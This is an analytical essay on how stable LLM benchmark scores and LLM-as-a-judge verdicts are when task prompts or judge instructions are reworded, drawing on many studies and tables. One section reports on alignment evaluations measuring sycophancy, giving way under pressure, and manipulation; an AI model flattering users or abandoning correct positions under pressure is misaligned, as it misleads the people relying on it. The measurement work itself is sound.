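On NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about a story, the rule-based method measured how many words the reply shared with the reference. It would give "Fifty years" a score of only 0.5 if the reference is "50 years". Some templates imitated a fairy tale, a game show or a military briefing, and a model might well pick up some of that style in its answer. The judge's rankings were much more consistent than the word-overlap rankings, as the mechanism predicts. However, the judge was hardest to validate on this benchmark, since its kappa with human labels was 0.67, similar to the 0.69 among the human annotators themselves.

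On MATH, Hua and colleagues extracted the final answer from its LaTeX box, normalised it and tested whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. These rules ranked the models as consistently as the judge did. Hua and colleagues conclude that a well-designed rule-based method can be about as stable as an LLM judge.

I would not read too much into that result, because the MATH templates were the mildest of all and mostly swapped headings such as "Problem" for "Task" or "Answer" for "Solution". The prompts also contained worked examples, which show a model how to lay out its answer regardless of the surrounding wording. The layout was therefore probably unlikely to change much, and the rules might have done much worse with the paraphrases that broke Llama-3's JSON.

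Rank correlation is a coarse measure when there are only four models. Swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8, and similar models can swap places after a tiny change in score. This probably explains why the judge's correlation on GPQA Diamond was only 0.50 for the four small models but 0.90 for all seven. If the proprietary models' scores are far from the others', adding them can raise the correlation even though each model's scores vary as much as before. Comparing the judge's 0.90 with the 0.15 for rule-based grading, which covers only the small models, would therefore exaggerate the benefit of using a judge.

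The results don't seem to depend much on the choice of judge. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge on ARC-Challenge, six of the seven models kept almost the same average score and spread. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. A judge can therefore make a model look somewhat more sensitive to paraphrasing than it is, even when the judge's own instruction stays the same.

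Two older models showed the same pattern as the newer ones. Llama-2 7B's standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points under rule-based scoring to 1.8 under the judge, and its average score rose from 37% to 56%. For Mistral 7B, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.0 and the average rose from 61% to 63%. Llama-2's 19-point rise suggests that rule-based scoring mostly erred by marking correct answers wrong, assuming the judge was not too lenient. If the rule-based method had marked wrong answers correct just as often, correcting its errors would have reduced the spread without raising the average so much.

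The human labels support that assumption. Three annotators checked 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. Their majority verdicts agreed with the judge's at a kappa of 0.92.

Hua and colleagues compared the spread of scores and the stability of rankings, but did not report how often the rule-based method and the judge gave the same verdict on the same output. Their results, together with Maiti and Chowdhury's, strongly support the mechanism. How far agreement falls will depend on the model, the rules and the paraphrase.

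### Some answers do change

The scoring is only part of the explanation. According to the same human labels, the model answered 27% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

| Benchmark | Tested model | Questions whose correctness changed under at least one template |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 9B | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 34% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 32% |
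| OpenBookQA | Gemma-2 9B | 20% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 9B | 14% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 12% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, citing the share of questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates, which is the complement of these figures. Their conclusion fairly describes average accuracy, but not individual answers. On ARC-Challenge, 7 of Gemma-2's 50 sampled answers changed in correctness, but its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point, so most of the changes must have cancelled out.

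A count over 12 templates also makes the instability look larger than it would with a single paraphrase, because a question counts if even one of the 12 deviates. Across templates, the human labels had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels) of 0.81. Chance disagreement between two-way labels can't exceed 50%, so swapping one template for another changed the correctness of at most (1 − 0.81) × 50%, or about 9.5%, of answers on average.

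Some of the changes may be labelling errors. If annotators mislabel 1% of answers at random, about 11% of stable questions will appear to change at least once in 12 labels. That could explain a good part of the figures for ARC-Challenge and SimpleQA. It can't explain the figure for GPQA Diamond, where nearly half the questions changed and the humans and the judge agreed almost perfectly. GPQA is also very hard for a 9B model, and a model that is close to guessing may well change its guess.

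The templates also differed in more than wording. Some labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and only some asked for a particular form of reply. A model might react to the labels and not to the wording, so the results may exaggerate how much real behaviour depends on wording. These differences also mean that the judge's scores stayed steady under changes larger than a rewording.

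Three other studies used paraphrases of the questions themselves. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. For the factual questions, four LLM judges labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers accepted a label only if at least three judges, including both proprietary ones, agreed on it. For mathematics, they normalised the answers so that equivalent forms of a number matched.

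Average accuracy mostly changed by less than 5 points, but the verdicts on individual questions changed more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% with the original wordings and 73.7% on average across all wordings. For 9.1% of the questions, the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across wordings, and 21.0% of the questions received at least two different labels. Judges assigned these labels, so a rigid extraction rule can't have caused the differences.

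Some of the label changes didn't affect correctness, though. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, yet 47% of the questions received more than one label, so most of those changes must have been between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Such a change has no effect on accuracy, but it is a change in behaviour that matters to users, who would rather hear "I don't know" than a false answer.

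Faulty paraphrases can also make a model look unstable. Faghih and colleagues had people check a sample, and for the word problems of GSM8K, the annotators agreed with the automatic check that two wordings were equivalent in 92.4% of cases. If a paraphrase changes a condition in a word problem, even a perfect model's answer won't match the reference. This might be why all 13 models lost a similar amount on GSM8K, between 3.3 and 6.4 points. When the researchers kept only the paraphrases that a second model, GPT-5, also accepted, the rate at which GPT-4.1's original verdict differed from the majority verdict fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, and Llama-3 8B's only from 13.7% to 13.1%. A large part of the two stronger models' measured instability therefore came from faulty paraphrases, while most of Llama-3 8B's seems to come from the model itself.

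Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran the largest of the three studies. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models. Every prompt included an instruction to reply with only the number of an option. The researchers took the most probable next token as the model's answer, so they used neither string matching on a full reply nor a judge. Since the instruction, the options and their order stayed the same, the layout of the reply could vary little.

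Even so, on average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings to 15–30% of the questions in each benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did worse and only one did better. The rankings hardly changed, though. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, whereas the log-likelihood rankings in Hua and colleagues' study were unstable. Lunardi and colleagues also took the most probable output, but they asked for it in a fixed form and changed only the question.

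Scores may have dropped because models had seen the original questions during training and partly remembered the answers. Lunardi and colleagues found that slightly more models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which would fit this explanation, but the trend was not statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since the researchers had not yet checked them by hand. A model can also change its answer without affecting its accuracy, by switching from one wrong option to another.

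More recent models mostly lose little accuracy when questions are paraphrased. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied three kinds of paraphrase to questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest loss of accuracy among the three. Averaged over the benchmarks, this loss was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.2 or less for the other open-weight models. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was the exception and lost 5.7 points.

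Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more than paraphrasing did. Typos, extra spaces and similar changes to words lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. The researchers suggest that paraphrases written by an LLM might even make questions easier by standardising the language. If so, the small losses from paraphrasing would understate the effect of the more varied wordings that real users write.

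*Brittlebench* runs on lm-evaluation-harness and asks models for the letter of an option. Romanou and colleagues did not compare its grades with a judge's, so GPT-5's 5.7-point loss under paraphrasing could have come from choosing wrong options, from writing out the option where it had previously given a letter, or from both. A judge would report the same loss if the cause was wrong choices, but almost none if it was the change in format.

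An instruction about layout can also change the answers themselves, as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' strict prompt did on GSM8K, which makes changes in layout harder to separate from changes in accuracy. If a paraphrase turns "finish with your answer" into "reply with your answer", some models may skip the reasoning and get more questions wrong. The layout would change, but the loss of accuracy would be real, and a good judge's scores would reflect it.

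These studies rule out neither explanation. Layout changes can shift a rule-based score enormously, as they did for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, and using an LLM judge removes much of that variation. Average accuracy usually still varies by a few points, and a larger number of individual answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. These changed answers do little to explain why string matching and judges agree less, because both graders can grade a changed answer correctly.

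### When the evaluation measures alignment

Alignment evaluations test whether a model is honest, flatters its users or tries to manipulate them. An LLM judge usually grades the answers, so it is less of a problem if an extraction rule fails on the way the model lays them out. If the score changes when the prompt is paraphrased, the change has to come from the model's behaviour, random variation or the judge.

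*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) is a benchmark that measures whether models give up correct positions under different kinds of pressure. It tests 90 scenarios in three phrasings each, and a judge scores how far the model gives way. Agreement between the phrasings was only moderate for all four models, although the broad ranking trends were stable. On factual questions, too, rankings were steadier than individual answers.

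A smaller test in 2026 tried to separate the effect of wording from random variation. A small team spent five days rewording seven prompts from evaluations of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used 26 kinds of variation, from typos to changes of tone, and tested 14 models. To measure how much the scores varied by chance, they ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

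The results were very noisy, and most kinds of variation had no consistent effect across models and evaluations. More capable models did not have clearly more stable scores. In the sycophancy evaluation, however, nearly every model's score changed more when the prompt was reworded than when the same prompt was rerun. Most models showed the same pattern for honesty and persuasion, but less clearly. The test used only two or three original prompts per evaluation, too few to show how common the effect is.

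Presenting the situation as hypothetical did consistently make the models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. But asking what a model would say in an imagined case is arguably a different request, and a model could reasonably answer it differently. It is harder to decide what counts as a paraphrase in an alignment evaluation than for a question about the price of a shirt, because the prompt's tone and framing can be part of what the model should respond to.

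A paraphrase could also make the two graders disagree on refusal tests that use phrase lists. If a politer request leads the model to gently change the subject instead of saying "I'm sorry, but I can't help", string matching will count the response as compliant, but a judge that recognises indirect refusals will not.

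## Does a judge keep its verdict when its own instruction is reworded?

An LLM judge usually keeps a yes-or-no verdict when someone rewords its instruction, but it often changes a rating on a five-point scale. In a 2026 benchmark of 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement by about 6 points when the judges decided whether a statement was true, and 18 points when they rated a text's coherence. A second study from 2026, with longer and more varied instructions, found larger effects for both kinds of verdict.

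These experiments change only the judge's instruction, not the graded text. For example, two of the instructions in the 25-judge benchmark are "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

When a judge's verdict changes after its instruction is reworded, the wording may not be the cause, because some judges change their verdicts even when the request is identical. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports three identical runs on MT-Bench, in which Qwen 3 gave the same judgment every time for only 61.3% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.563 for Qwen 3 and 0.265 for Llama 3.1. Counting every changed verdict as an effect of rewording would include this noise, so the baseline has to be the judge's agreement with itself when the same request is repeated.

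### Paraphrase agreement minus repeat agreement

The 25-judge benchmark has 880 items in four tasks. The researchers wrote five short instructions for each task, and every judge graded each item under two of them. They also sent identical requests a second time. Their measure is:

effect of rewording = paraphrase agreement − repeat agreement

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a text the same coherence rating under both wordings of the instruction 79.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% when the request was repeated unchanged. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points, and random variation between runs explains almost none of the changed ratings.

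The table shows the average loss for each task. It leaves out judges with a repeat agreement below 0.90 on that task.

| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Judges | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | how coherent a text is, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 0.181 |
| Factuality | whether a statement is correct | 250 | 24 | 0.057 |
| Preference | which of two replies is better | 130 | 20 | 0.045 |
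| Relevance | which of two passages better fits a query | 250 | 24 | 0.034 |

The researchers treated a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. The average loss is clearly above 0.02 for all four tasks if every judge is counted as independent. However, seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods, so their results provide less evidence than seven independent ones. After a correction for which company made each judge, all four averages are still above the threshold, but only coherence and factuality are clearly above it. Preference narrowly fails to meet that standard, and relevance fails by more.

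Judges differed a lot in stability. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 on coherence and less than 0.02 on each of the other tasks, while Llama 4 Scout lost 0.330 on coherence and between 0.070 and 0.131 on the others. Size didn't predict stability in Qwen3, the only family that allowed a comparison. On factuality, Qwen3 lost 0.060 at 8 billion parameters, 0.042 at 14 billion and 0.044 at 32 billion, and on relevance the largest model lost the most. The benchmark includes no OpenAI models.

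### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting paraphrase agreement from repeat agreement can make an unreliable judge look unaffected by rewording. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B had a repeat agreement of 1.000 and a paraphrase agreement of 0.668, a loss of 0.332. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had 0.630 and 0.628, a loss of only 0.002. DeepSeek kept its rating under a new wording slightly less often than Llama did, but its loss was smaller because it changed its rating almost as often when the wording stayed the same.

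Some algebra shows why. Suppose a judge gives verdict k with probability p<sub>k</sub> under one wording and q<sub>k</sub> under the other. Two verdicts under different wordings match with probability Σ p<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>. Two verdicts under the same wording match with probability Σ p<sub>k</sub>² or Σ q<sub>k</sub>², and repeat agreement is the average of these. Therefore:

effect of rewording = Σ p<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub> − ½(Σ p<sub>k</sub>² + Σ q<sub>k</sub>²) = −½ Σ (p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)²

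If a rewording moves a deterministic judge from always answering YES to always answering NO, the effect on that item is −½ × (1 + 1) = −1. If it moves a noisy judge from 60% YES to 40% YES, the effect is −½ × (0.04 + 0.04) = −0.04. The more likely verdict flips in both cases, but the measured effect is 25 times smaller for the noisy judge.

The formula also gives a negative expected effect whenever two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities. Showing that a loss differs from zero therefore proves very little, and its size matters much more.

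This is why the researchers excluded results with low repeat agreement, which removed 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. Including them would reduce the coherence loss from 0.181 to 0.158 and hardly change the others.

The way an evaluator runs a judge can have the same masking effect. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software that sent items in batches of fifty, its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and its paraphrase agreement fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The measured loss, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less reliable on both measures.

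### Five wordings and a human comparison

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found larger effects. They took existing judge instructions, had Claude 3 Opus write four variants of each, and ran all five wordings on five judge models at near-zero temperature. With 33 combinations of dataset and grading task, this made 825 conditions.

As a baseline, they ran fixed instructions five times on 100 samples per model, and Fleiss' kappa across those runs was 0.89. The next table gives kappa across the five wordings, first averaged over the judges and then as a range from the least to the most stable judge.

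| What the judge decides | Scale | Average kappa | Range over five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply interesting? | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Is the reply good overall? | yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |
| Is the reply specific to the conversation? | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Is the reply understandable? | yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Does the answer match the reference? | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
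| Does the evidence support the answer? | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| How good is the reply? (MT-Bench) | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Does the reply convey the reference's content? | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |

These task figures average 0.40. The paper's text describes a fall from 0.89 to 0.24, which doesn't match its table, so the comparisons below use 0.40. Both 0.40 and 0.24 are far below the baseline.

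Random sampling can lower agreement about as much as rewording the instruction. When Subasic and colleagues repeated the identical runs at a temperature of 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39.

Rewording the instruction barely changed the verdicts of some judges on some tasks. GPT-oss-120B had a kappa of 0.85 when it compared answers with a reference, and Kimi-K2.5 had 0.90 when it checked answers against evidence. But GPT-oss-120B's kappa was only 0.15 when it decided whether a reply was interesting, so a judge that is stable on one task may not be on another.

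The researchers also gave the reworded instructions to ten people, who graded 650 examples. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, even though disagreements between people also lowered it. The paper describes the human figures as "normalized to 0–1". If that means rescaling from a range of −1 to 1, the human kappa would be 0.60 on the usual scale. That is still well above the judges' 0.40, but the gap would be half as large.

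Rewording the instruction hardly changed how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores. On three datasets, the correlations were 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the original wording, and 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49 with the best of the five wordings for each dataset. No wording was best on all three. Rewording seems mostly to move the errors to different items, so an evaluator can't get rid of them by finding one good instruction.

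### When the winner changes

A rewording that changes where a judge makes its errors can still change which tested model ranks first. Subasic and colleagues had the same judge model rank four tested models under each of the five wordings, using 100 samples per task.

| Task | Average Kendall's tau between wordings | Rewordings that changed the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |
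| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Reply quality (persona conversations) | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| Reply quality (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Reply quality (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |

Four models form six pairs, and a tau of 0.18 means that the rankings from two wordings differed on the order of about 2.5 of those pairs on average. On SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

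The rankings were least stable on answer correctness, even though individual verdicts there were among the more stable. They were perfectly stable on DailyDialog, although the MT-Bench instructions used there had one of the lowest kappas. The gaps between the tested models could explain this. If all four answer nearly the same number of questions correctly, a few changed verdicts can reorder them. If one wording lowers every reply's score by a point, many scores change but the order doesn't.

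### Ratings and yes-or-no verdicts

A judge's verdict can change in more ways on a five-point scale than on a yes-or-no question. The 25-judge benchmark tested this effect by converting the coherence ratings to two classes, with 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low. The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so about three fifths of the effect came from the width of the scale. The remaining loss was only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most changes on the full scale were of a single point.

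This doesn't prove that a judge is steadier when it gives yes-or-no verdicts. If a rewording makes a judge much less sure of a YES but doesn't move it to NO, the recorded verdict stays the same. On a five-point scale, the same shift might turn a 5 into a 4.

Subasic and colleagues' results seem to show more agreement across wordings for ratings than for yes-or-no tasks, with an average kappa of 0.46 for ratings and 0.34 for yes-or-no tasks. But the verdict from the original wording matched the consensus of the five verdicts in 94.7% of yes-or-no cases, compared with 44.0% for ratings.

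Both can be true if nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge gives the same yes-or-no verdict under two wordings for 91% of items, which is about the average for factuality in the 25-judge benchmark. Kappa then depends on how often it replies YES:

| Share of YES verdicts under each wording | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
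| 95% | 0.91 | 0.905 | 0.05 |

This could happen if almost every reply in a dataset is understandable. But an evaluator wants to find the few that aren't, and a low kappa correctly indicates that the judge doesn't identify them consistently.

A third study gives unclear evidence. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, collected instructions from people and language models for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They tested 24 instructions for each of three formats: yes-or-no, a scale from 0 to 3, and a choice between two passages. They conclude that the scale is the most sensitive to the instruction, but their table of variances doesn't show this. Across the human-written instructions, GPT-4o's kappa with human labels had a standard deviation of about 0.31 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.03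 for the scale. These instructions were also written independently, so they differ more than paraphrases do.

### Why the two studies found effects of different sizes

Some of the difference arises because the 25-judge benchmark reports raw agreement, while Subasic and colleagues report kappa. Half of the benchmark's factuality statements are true and half are false, so a raw agreement of 0.91 on them corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8, still far above the 0.26 to 0.39 that Subasic and colleagues report for yes-or-no tasks. Lopsided verdicts could explain much of the remaining gap, as in the table above.

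The number of wordings affects average agreement less than it seems to. Each benchmark item gets only two wordings, but the pairs come from a set of five, and Fleiss' kappa also averages over pairs. The number does affect how many items have a verdict that ever changes. If one of five yes-or-no verdicts on an item differs from the rest, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. An average disagreement of 9% between pairs could therefore mean that the verdict changes at least once on 23% of items.

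The choice of judge models doesn't explain much either, because Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies. In the benchmark, it gave the same factuality verdict under two wordings for 95.2% of items. In Subasic and colleagues' study, its kappa was 0.38 for answer correctness and between 0.21 and 0.44 on the yes-or-no tasks.

The tasks and instructions differ more. There is often no settled answer to whether a reply is interesting, as there usually is to whether a statement is true, and a small change of emphasis can decide a borderline case. The benchmark's instructions are a sentence or two long and differ by a few words. Subasic and colleagues' variants change the role the judge should adopt, the layout and the descriptions of the scores. One variant describes only the two ends of a five-point scale, and another describes all five points.

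### Do the paraphrases ask for the same thing?

A judge *should* sometimes change its verdict if the new instruction differs slightly in meaning. This is a serious objection to some of Subasic and colleagues' results. Their original MT-Bench instruction lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as qualities to consider. One variant instead lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness, and another lists accuracy and completeness. A dull but correct reply could reasonably get different scores under these instructions. They also had judges rate summaries on four qualities, and for three of these, one variant gives the judge new information by adding a reference summary.

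Three annotators rated how far pairs of instructions required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which suggests that the tasks were similar but not identical. But the ten people who graded under these wordings agreed much better than the judges did, so the differences in meaning probably don't explain the whole effect. The instructions for checking an answer against evidence are closer to true paraphrases, and their kappa was 0.69. The MT-Bench figure of 0.28 is weaker evidence that harmless rewording changes verdicts.

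The instructions in the 25-judge benchmark look more alike, but nobody independently checked that they were equivalent. In an earlier design, one instruction asked whether a response was accurate and another asked whether it contained errors. A judge that correctly answered YES to the first had to answer NO to the second, and the scoring counted this as a contradiction. The researchers have since removed all such reversed questions.

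In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) checked much more strictly whether their rewrites kept the original meaning. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions along with a safety policy, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers rewrote the policy by changing its sentence structure, swapping in synonyms or moving its exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including what it prohibited, which exceptions it allowed and what to do when in doubt. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found no difference on any point.

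Even so, some judges changed their verdicts more often after the policy was rewritten than when they received the same version again. The first column of figures below is the sum of the other two.

| Judge | Verdicts changed after an equivalent rewrite | Verdicts changed on a rerun | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
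| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini changed nearly as many verdicts as Gemini 3 Flash, but mostly through noise. Its excess over the baseline was 1.1%, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the test, had no excess at all. The method may slightly understate the excess for noisy judges, because it compares the verdict after a rewrite with the majority of three earlier verdicts, while the rerun rate compares single verdicts with each other. A majority is steadier than a single verdict, so noise alone produces fewer changes after a rewrite than between reruns.

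Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, with an excess of 9.1%. In one case, an agent had refused a clearly illegal request. The judge's verdict flipped when the exceptions moved to the front of the policy, although none of them applied.

The judges clearly followed the content of the policy, and its wording had a smaller, unwanted effect. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. No equivalent rewrite had an excess above 10.4%. They therefore overstate their results when they conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes in policy.

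A judge that is stable under one policy may not be stable under another. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four smaller judges under one policy, but the largest of all under a second.

### How a sensitive judge can give steady scores

Hua and colleagues found that an LLM judge makes a model's score less sensitive to rewording of the task prompt when the judge instruction is kept fixed. This does not conflict with the results in this section, which come from rewording the judge instruction while keeping the graded output fixed.

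A judge's scores can stay stable when the task prompt is reworded but shift when the judge's own instruction is reworded. Suppose that under one judge instruction, a model scores 70%, 71% and 70% with three different task prompts. Under a stricter-sounding judge instruction, it scores 62%, 63% and 62%. Within either set, the model seems almost unaffected by how its prompt is worded. But comparing a score from the first set with one from the second would show a drop of about eight points that came entirely from the change in the judge's instruction.

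Hua and colleagues' judge also had an easier task than many of those above, because it had a reference for each answer. Rewording its instruction would probably have changed fewer verdicts than rewording an instruction to rate coherence or general quality.

### Combining verdicts from several wordings

Taking more votes from a judge under one instruction reduces random noise but doesn't remove the effect of the instruction's wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI judges choose between pairs of good replies. At a temperature of 1, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%. In a smaller test on ten questions, Yagubyan took 20 votes under each of two instructions, and the winner differed between the instructions in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these may have been near-ties that flipped by chance, and the second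 instruction also added step-by-step directions.

Subasic and colleagues instead combined the verdicts from all five wordings. The table shows how well different combinations correlated with human scores.

| Dataset | Original wording alone | Most common score | Average of five | Only items where a majority agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
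| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The last column has the best results, but it excludes every item on which no score received more than half the votes. In the rating tasks, these were 41% of items and probably the hardest to grade. Averaging keeps every item and still raises the correlation by 0.05 to 0.12, so it gives a fairer estimate of the benefit. Taking the most common score helped on one dataset and did worse than the original wording on the other two.

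It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from using different wordings, because Subasic and colleagues didn't compare their method with five randomly sampled verdicts under one wording, which would take the same amount of compute.

Five wordings normally cost five calls per item. To save money, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the consensus, so that only doubtful items needed further calls. They report an average cost of 1.99 calls per item and say that the method recovers 86% of the decisions from full aggregation. The cost estimate assumes that the classifier recognises 69.4% of stable items and that the rest need 4.247 calls on average:

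0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 4.247 = 1.99

This is the cost for items whose first verdict is stable. The classifier sends 85.1% of *unstable* items for further calls, so those cost about 3.76 calls each. In the rating tasks, only 44% of first verdicts matched a consensus, which would bring the average to about 3.0 calls:

0.44 × 1.99 + 0.56 × 3.76 = 2.98

That would save 40% compared with always using five wordings, instead of the reported 60%. For yes-or-no questions, the first verdict nearly always matches the consensus, so the average would be close to two calls, but the other four wordings rarely change the result.

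## What does steady instruction-following imply about a judge's consistency?

A model that follows reworded instructions consistently will probably give its verdicts in a format a program can read. There is little evidence that it will also keep the same verdict when someone rewords the judge instruction.

Steady instruction-following might imply consistent judging, because a judge is a language model following an instruction. A model that behaves the same way when its instructions are reworded should then also judge the same way when its grading prompt is reworded. If this were right, an evaluator could pick a stable judge using an instruction-following benchmark.

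For a judge, "following the instruction" covers replying in the requested format, giving the same verdict each time, and giving the right verdict. A judge can do some of these without the others. Tiwari's two judges were consistent but inaccurate. A judge that writes a paragraph when asked for one word may be right every time, but the program reading its reply might not find the verdict.

### Ten versions of the same request

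Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested how steadily 46 models follow instructions. They started from the 541 prompts of IFEval, whose requirements a program can check. A language model wrote nine altered versions of each, and an automatic checker filtered out flawed ones. The resulting set, IFEval++, contains 541 groups of ten prompts.

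Their metric, reliable@k, gives a model credit for a group only if it passes all k prompts:

reliable@k = groups in which the model passes all k prompts / all groups

Here is an invented example with k = 4.

| Requirement | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 400 words | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Reply in JSON | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
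| No commas | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0 |
| Exactly two paragraphs | pass | fail | fail | pass | 0 |

The model passes every original prompt and 13 of the 16 prompts overall (81%), but its reliable@4 is 50%.

Only three of the nine altered versions in IFEval++ are paraphrases. Three add a compatible requirement, and three change the original requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The third column below covers only the original prompt and its three paraphrases.

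| Model | Accuracy on IFEval | reliable@4, paraphrases only | reliable@10 | Relative drop from accuracy to reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

The near-ceiling IFEval scores and the drops of up to 61.8% in the abstract come from different models. The largest drop was in a tiny model that already failed 42% of the original prompts. GPT-5, which scored near the ceiling, lost 17.5 points over all ten versions and 5.5 over the paraphrases.

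Some of GPT-5's drop from 95.9% to 78.4% comes from the metric, which requires the model to pass all ten prompts in a group. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9%, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time (0.959<sup>10</sup>). Its actual score is higher because its failures cluster in the same groups.

Reliable@k also differs from the measures used for judges. It gives no credit to a model that fails all ten versions in the same way, even though that model is perfectly consistent. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict under every wording still has perfect paraphrase agreement. IFEval++ scores only whether the reply meets the stated requirements, not the quality of its content, so it tests something close to a judge's format compliance rather than its verdicts.

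### A program still has to read the verdict

Format compliance matters for a judge because its pipeline also ends in string matching. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, describes a program that tries six rules in order, starting with a search for a verdict in a LaTeX box. If the first five rules find nothing, the program takes the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text, so it would count "I can't call this answer correct" as a verdict of "correct". The stricter parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, never infers a verdict from free text, so it would return no verdict for that reply.

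A parsing mistake can ruin the results of a good judge. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a first run with 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT. These verdicts gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 100% initial accuracy on trivia questions. A search for "CORRECT" also matches "INCORRECT", because the longer word contains the shorter one. The researchers fixed the parser by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first.

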